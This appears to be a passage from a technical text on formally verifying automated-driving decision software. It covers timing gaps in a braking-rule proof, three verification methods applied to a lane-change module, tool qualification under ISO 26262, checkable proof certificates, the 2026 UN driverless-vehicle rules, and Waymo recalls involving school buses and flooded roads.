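*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo vehicles in Phoenix, Arizona, did not recognise signs closing a motorway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. A decision layer proven never to enter a closed road would have made the same mistake if the perception system had marked the road as open.

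Timing can undo the proof for the braking rule with a threshold of 3. In that model, a step lasts one second, and the vehicle measures the gap, decides and changes its speed at the same instant. A real car needs perhaps a few tenths of a second for this. The model can represent such a delay only as zero steps or as one, and the proof uses zero. If we round up instead, the rule has to work with the gap from the previous step, and the vehicle crashes:

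(7,0) → (6,1) → (4,2) → (2,2) → (0,2)

In (2,2), the rule still uses the old gap of 4, which is above the threshold, so the vehicle keeps its speed and covers the last two cells. If the threshold is raised to 4, the vehicle can still crash. A threshold of 5 is safe, but the vehicle may then stop 20 metres from the obstacle. A real delay of 0.3 seconds might not cause a collision, but the original proof does not rule out a collision. Time steps of a tenth of a second would represent the delay accurately.

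Code can fail in ways that the model leaves out. Suppose a planner calculates the time to a collision by dividing the gap by the closing speed, using whole numbers. If both cars drive at the same speed, the program divides by zero and may stop. A model that represents this calculation only as a yes/no variable for "enough time" contains no division, so a proof about the model would not reveal the error.

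### One lane-change module, three methods

In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) applied three formal methods to the same software module, which manages the phases of a lane change, at Zenuity, a Swedish developer of automated driving. In every cycle, a strategic planner requests a change to the left, a change to the right or no change. The module tracks the manoeuvre's progress and instructs a path planner, which computes the motion.

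Earlier work at Zenuity had found a dangerous fault in which the vehicle could indicate right, check that the right lane was clear and then move left. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore checked the requirement that a vehicle changing lane always moves to the side it has indicated.

In supervisory control theory, engineers describe both the system and the requirement as state machines that run together. They mark some states as acceptable end points, and the program Supremica checks whether the system can always still reach one of them. In CTL, this property is AG EF marked. The machine for the lane-change requirement compares the two sides when a lane change finishes and, if they differ, enters an unmarked location that it can never leave.

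TLA+ is a language in which formulas relate the old and new values of variables, like the step relation T in symbolic model checking. Its model checker is TLC. Here the requirement is an invariant:

G ¬(finished ∧ indicated side ≠ side of the lane change)

Deductive verification works on a program instead of a model. SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada, lets programmers attach a contract to each procedure, with one condition that must hold when the procedure starts and another that must hold when it ends. The SPARK tools then try to prove that the code always leads from the first condition to the second.

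| | Supremica | TLA+ and TLC | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the requirement | a state the system cannot leave | an invariant | a condition at the end of a procedure |
| Relation to the original MATLAB code | state machine written by hand, 144 transitions and 20 variables | 250 lines written by hand, 20 variables | rewritten in Ada |
| Result | violation, shown in 43 events | violation, shown in 5 steps | no clear answer |
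| Errors such as division by zero | hard to include | hard to include | checked automatically |

Supremica took less than a second for 1,522,117 reachable states. Its counterexample is probably longer than the TLA+ one because the Supremica model has a separate event for almost every line of code, while one TLA+ step covers a whole function call.

SPARK could not prove the requirement from a single contract for the whole module, so the researchers added contracts to individual procedures. SPARK then proved most of these contracts, but not the requirement. A failed proof can mean that the code is wrong or that the contracts are too weak. The results from Supremica and TLC suggested that the code was wrong, but SPARK's feedback was not enough to determine which was the case. Selvaraj and colleagues concluded that they should have divided the requirement into contracts before writing the code.

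In principle, SPARK stays closest to the code because it analyses the source itself. In this project, though, the source was a new Ada version of a MATLAB program, so a successful proof would have covered the Ada version, not the software Zenuity was developing. All three methods therefore relied on manual translation.

### A missing assumption and a misleading property

A year earlier, Krook, Zita and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and Synthesis of the Lane Change Function of an Autonomous Vehicle*, had tried to repair the same module automatically. They required that the direction stored in the module never differ from the planner's request for more than one update, and used Supremica to remove all behaviour that could lead to a violation.

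Three algorithms produced equivalent repairs, but only one repair was readable. The first was a machine with 517,170 states. The second consisted of three smaller machines whose states no longer corresponded to those of the module. The algorithm based on binary decision diagrams returned short conditions on individual events, which revealed a problem. The repair worked by restricting the planner. If the request and the stored direction already differed, the planner could request only the stored direction.

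The repaired module was therefore correct only if another module, the planner, behaved in a way that nobody had required. A planner that requested the left lane and then changed the request could break this assumption. When Krook and colleagues specified that the module cannot control the planner's requests, Supremica found that no repair existed.

They then allowed Supremica to change the stored direction. The new repair satisfied the property by copying the latest request into the stored direction, which was "not the behavior sought for". A vehicle that had prepared to move left could then switch to the right partway through. The module should instead return to the state in which it chooses a direction. Changing two conditions by hand achieved this in a small version of the model.

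Once engineers have written an assumption down, the vehicle can monitor it while driving. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, include this in the proof itself. Their statements have the form

A : [P] α [Q] : G

If P is true at the start and the assumption A stays true, the program α keeps the guarantee G true throughout and ends with Q true. In the main example, a vehicle has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. One rule guarantees that it gets there without a collision, as long as the other cars keep constant speeds. If a car changes speed, the vehicle switches to the ordinary distance rule of RSS, which guarantees only that it does not collide. The proof covers both rules and the switch, but it still depends on the weaker assumptions of RSS, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead brakes.

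### Learning the model from the code

Translating code by hand takes time and can introduce errors. Selvaraj's doctoral thesis, *Safety Proofs for Automated Driving using Formal Methods* (2022), describes an attempt to learn a model of the lane-change module automatically. The learning program interacts with the code and builds a state machine from how it reacts.

The researchers tried two algorithms. L*, which works with sequences of events, did not produce a model, even though they simplified the task several times and used two tools. The Modular Plant Learner, which works with the program's states, succeeded, but only after they merged some of the variables in the code. The merging made it difficult to express the requirement about the indicated side, and they did not formally verify the learned model. The experiment therefore shows that a program can extract a model from real driving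 code, but not yet that the model is detailed enough to be useful. The automatic translation of C++ code at Bosch and Cariad went further, since it led to counterexamples.

### What the safety standards ask

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. According to Selvaraj, the standard recommends formal methods for the higher levels and makes no recommendation for or against them at the lower ones, but it does not require a proof. Selvaraj also notes that the rating of how well people could avoid harm assumes a human driver who can react, which does not suit a driverless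 car.

For example, in BMW's system for switching between computers, Schmid and colleagues list level D for choosing a working backup after a failure and for staying on the planned path in normal operation. Staying on the path after the switch requires only level B, because the car is then slowing down.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A camera may work as designed and still fail to recognise a road sign in an unusual position, and a planning rule may be unsuitable for a situation its designers did not consider. Selvaraj lists a lack of situational awareness and variations in sensor performance as typical causes. A proof about the decision layer can help only with unsuitable planning rules.

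### Testing the checker

An error in a verification tool can raise a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time, or miss a violation, which can leave a fault in the car. A violation could be missed if, for example, a control program starts thousands of NuSMV runs and counts every run without a counterexample as a success. A run that crashes before it checks anything would then be counted as a proof.

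ISO 26262 therefore requires engineers to assess whether an error in a tool could affect safety and whether somebody would notice it. If an error could be dangerous and go unnoticed, they have to qualify the tool. They can evaluate how its developers built it, rely on experience from earlier use, or test it.

The BMW team tested NuSMV together with its own control program. The engineers deliberately inserted faults into the state machines, the connections and the table of expected operating modes, then used these to test whether the checker detected violations. They also tested the specifications, most of which have the form "if this failure occurs, the system must reach that mode". For a selection of failures, they ran three versions:

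| Version | Expected result |
|---|---|
| if the condition holds, the system reaches the target | no violation |
| if the condition holds, the system does not reach the target | violation |
| if the condition does not hold, the system does not reach the target | no violation |

The second version also detects a vacuously true specification. If the condition never occurs in the model, NuSMV finds no violation of the second version either, so the engineers know that something is wrong.

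These tests are good at finding mistakes in how engineers use the checker, such as a wrongly written formula. They are weaker evidence that NuSMV's own code is correct, because an error might appear only in a calculation that none of the tests triggered. The team also limited how many people could use the tool, and an independent review confirmed that the procedure complied with ISO 26262.

### Proofs that a second program can check

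Engineers do not have to trust a complicated tool if it supplies evidence for each answer. A counterexample is evidence of a violation because anyone can replay it. If the tool finds no violation, it must supply a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

For the braking rule with a threshold of 3, the invariant that IC3 found can serve as the certificate. A second program only needs to check that the invariant holds in the starting state, that none of the 28 steps from states satisfying it leads to a state that violates it, and that it excludes every collision. A few lines of code can do this, and the check does not depend on how IC3 found the invariant or whether its program contains errors. For larger models, a solver can do the three checks. Many SAT solvers can record the conditions they learn during a search, and a checker can then confirm that each condition follows from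 the earlier ones, up to the final contradiction. Czerner, Esparza and Winslow's checker does something similar for calculations with decision diagrams.

A certificate removes the need to rely on the search, which is the most complicated part of the tool. The simple checker and the program that translates the model into formulas still have to be correct.

### The approval rules of 2026

Manufacturers combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Selvaraj proposes building it in two parts. First, a proof shows that a model of the whole system meets a safety goal. The model's assumptions about each component, for example that the brakes provide a certain deceleration, become requirements for that component. Second, proofs or tests show that each real component meets its requirements.

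The safety case is now central to international rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a global technical regulation that also serves countries with other systems, such as the United States.

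GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the global text. Manufacturers must

- run a safety management system,
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads,
- document a safety case, and
- monitor the vehicles after deployment and report on them.

Formal proof is not on this list. The rules rely on an evidence-based argument rather than a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer should therefore be able to include a proof, but it would not replace the required tests. How much weight an authority gives a proof may depend on a guidance document for the new rules, which was still being revised in September 2026.

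A proposed amendment from June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation tool. The same requirement would make sense for formal models, since most gaps between a model and a car are limitations of this kind.

The European Union has had its own approval regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The Council of the EU prepared a common position for the June vote on the new UN regulation. China's representative said in January that the country's national regulation is based on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

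In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft and how it might relate to future domestic rules. The agency's main tools for automated driving are still incident reports, investigations and recalls. The resulting public filings describe what went wrong in deployed vehicles, so we can ask whether a proof would have helped.

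### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles sometimes drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (*ODI Resume*, 2025). In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

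The cause was a conflict between two features of the software, one designed to stop for school buses and the other to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. While a vehicle was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the vehicle as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Both features already existed, but the fault appeared only after a software release on 20 August changed how the vehicles predict the intentions of other road users.

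A check of single decisions could have found this fault. Suppose b is true if a school bus is showing its stop signals ahead, i if the software believes it is obstructing a priority vehicle, and p if the vehicle drives past the bus. In a simplified version of the behaviour in the filing, the vehicle passes if there is no such bus or if it believes it is in the way. The requirement is that p is never true when b is true, so the program calculates

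(p ↔ (¬b ∨ i)) ∧ b ∧ p = b ∧ i ∧ p

The result is not 0, and the only path to 1 is the fault in the filing.

Whether the check finds the conflict depends on the environment model. If engineers had let i take either value, they could have found the conflict before August, while the cars were still behaving correctly. If they had instead assumed that a vehicle waiting for a school bus never believes it is obstructing anyone, the assumption would have matched what they saw on the road, and the faulty rule would have passed. The August release would then have broken the assumption without changing the rule, so engineers would have had to test the assumption again for the new prediction software.

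The property's wording matters too. In the first known incident, on 22 September, the vehicle slowed to 5 mph and then continued. A property such as "once stopped for a school bus, remain stopped" would not have covered it, because the filing does not mention a complete stop. The property also needs exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the vehicle past. If a trained network weighs the two aims, the engineers would need to enforce the property with a shield or monitor.

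Waymo's remedy prioritized stopping for the bus over getting out of the way. The company began installing it on 5 November, about six weeks after the first known incident. Waymo could have checked the rule before the August release.

### Waymo and the flooded road

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo vehicle without passengers came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Waymo recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) documents.

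The perception system had given a warning, so the decision layer could have reacted correctly. If the rule is to slow down where the property requires a stop, checking single decisions immediately finds the mismatch. But someone first has to think of flooding and include it in the model.

Proving that the car stops before the water also requires a model of its motion. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If it detects the water only 30 metres ahead, it still enters at about 20 mph, whatever its decision rule. A proof would therefore have to assume a minimum detection distance or a limit on speed when flooding is possible.

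The right property is less obvious than for the school bus, because the software had detected only that the water *might* be too deep. A car that stops for every possible flood may stop for a puddle on a fast road and be hit from behind. A probabilistic model could compare this risk with that of driving into deep water, but it would need reliable estimates of how often a detected puddle is really a flood.

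Waymo first responded by restricting where and when its vehicles drive, using weather information and changes to its maps. In a proof, this would amount to an assumption that the vehicle does not encounter a flooded high-speed road. The restrictions make the assumption more likely to hold, but a sudden storm or a map error could still make it false. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.
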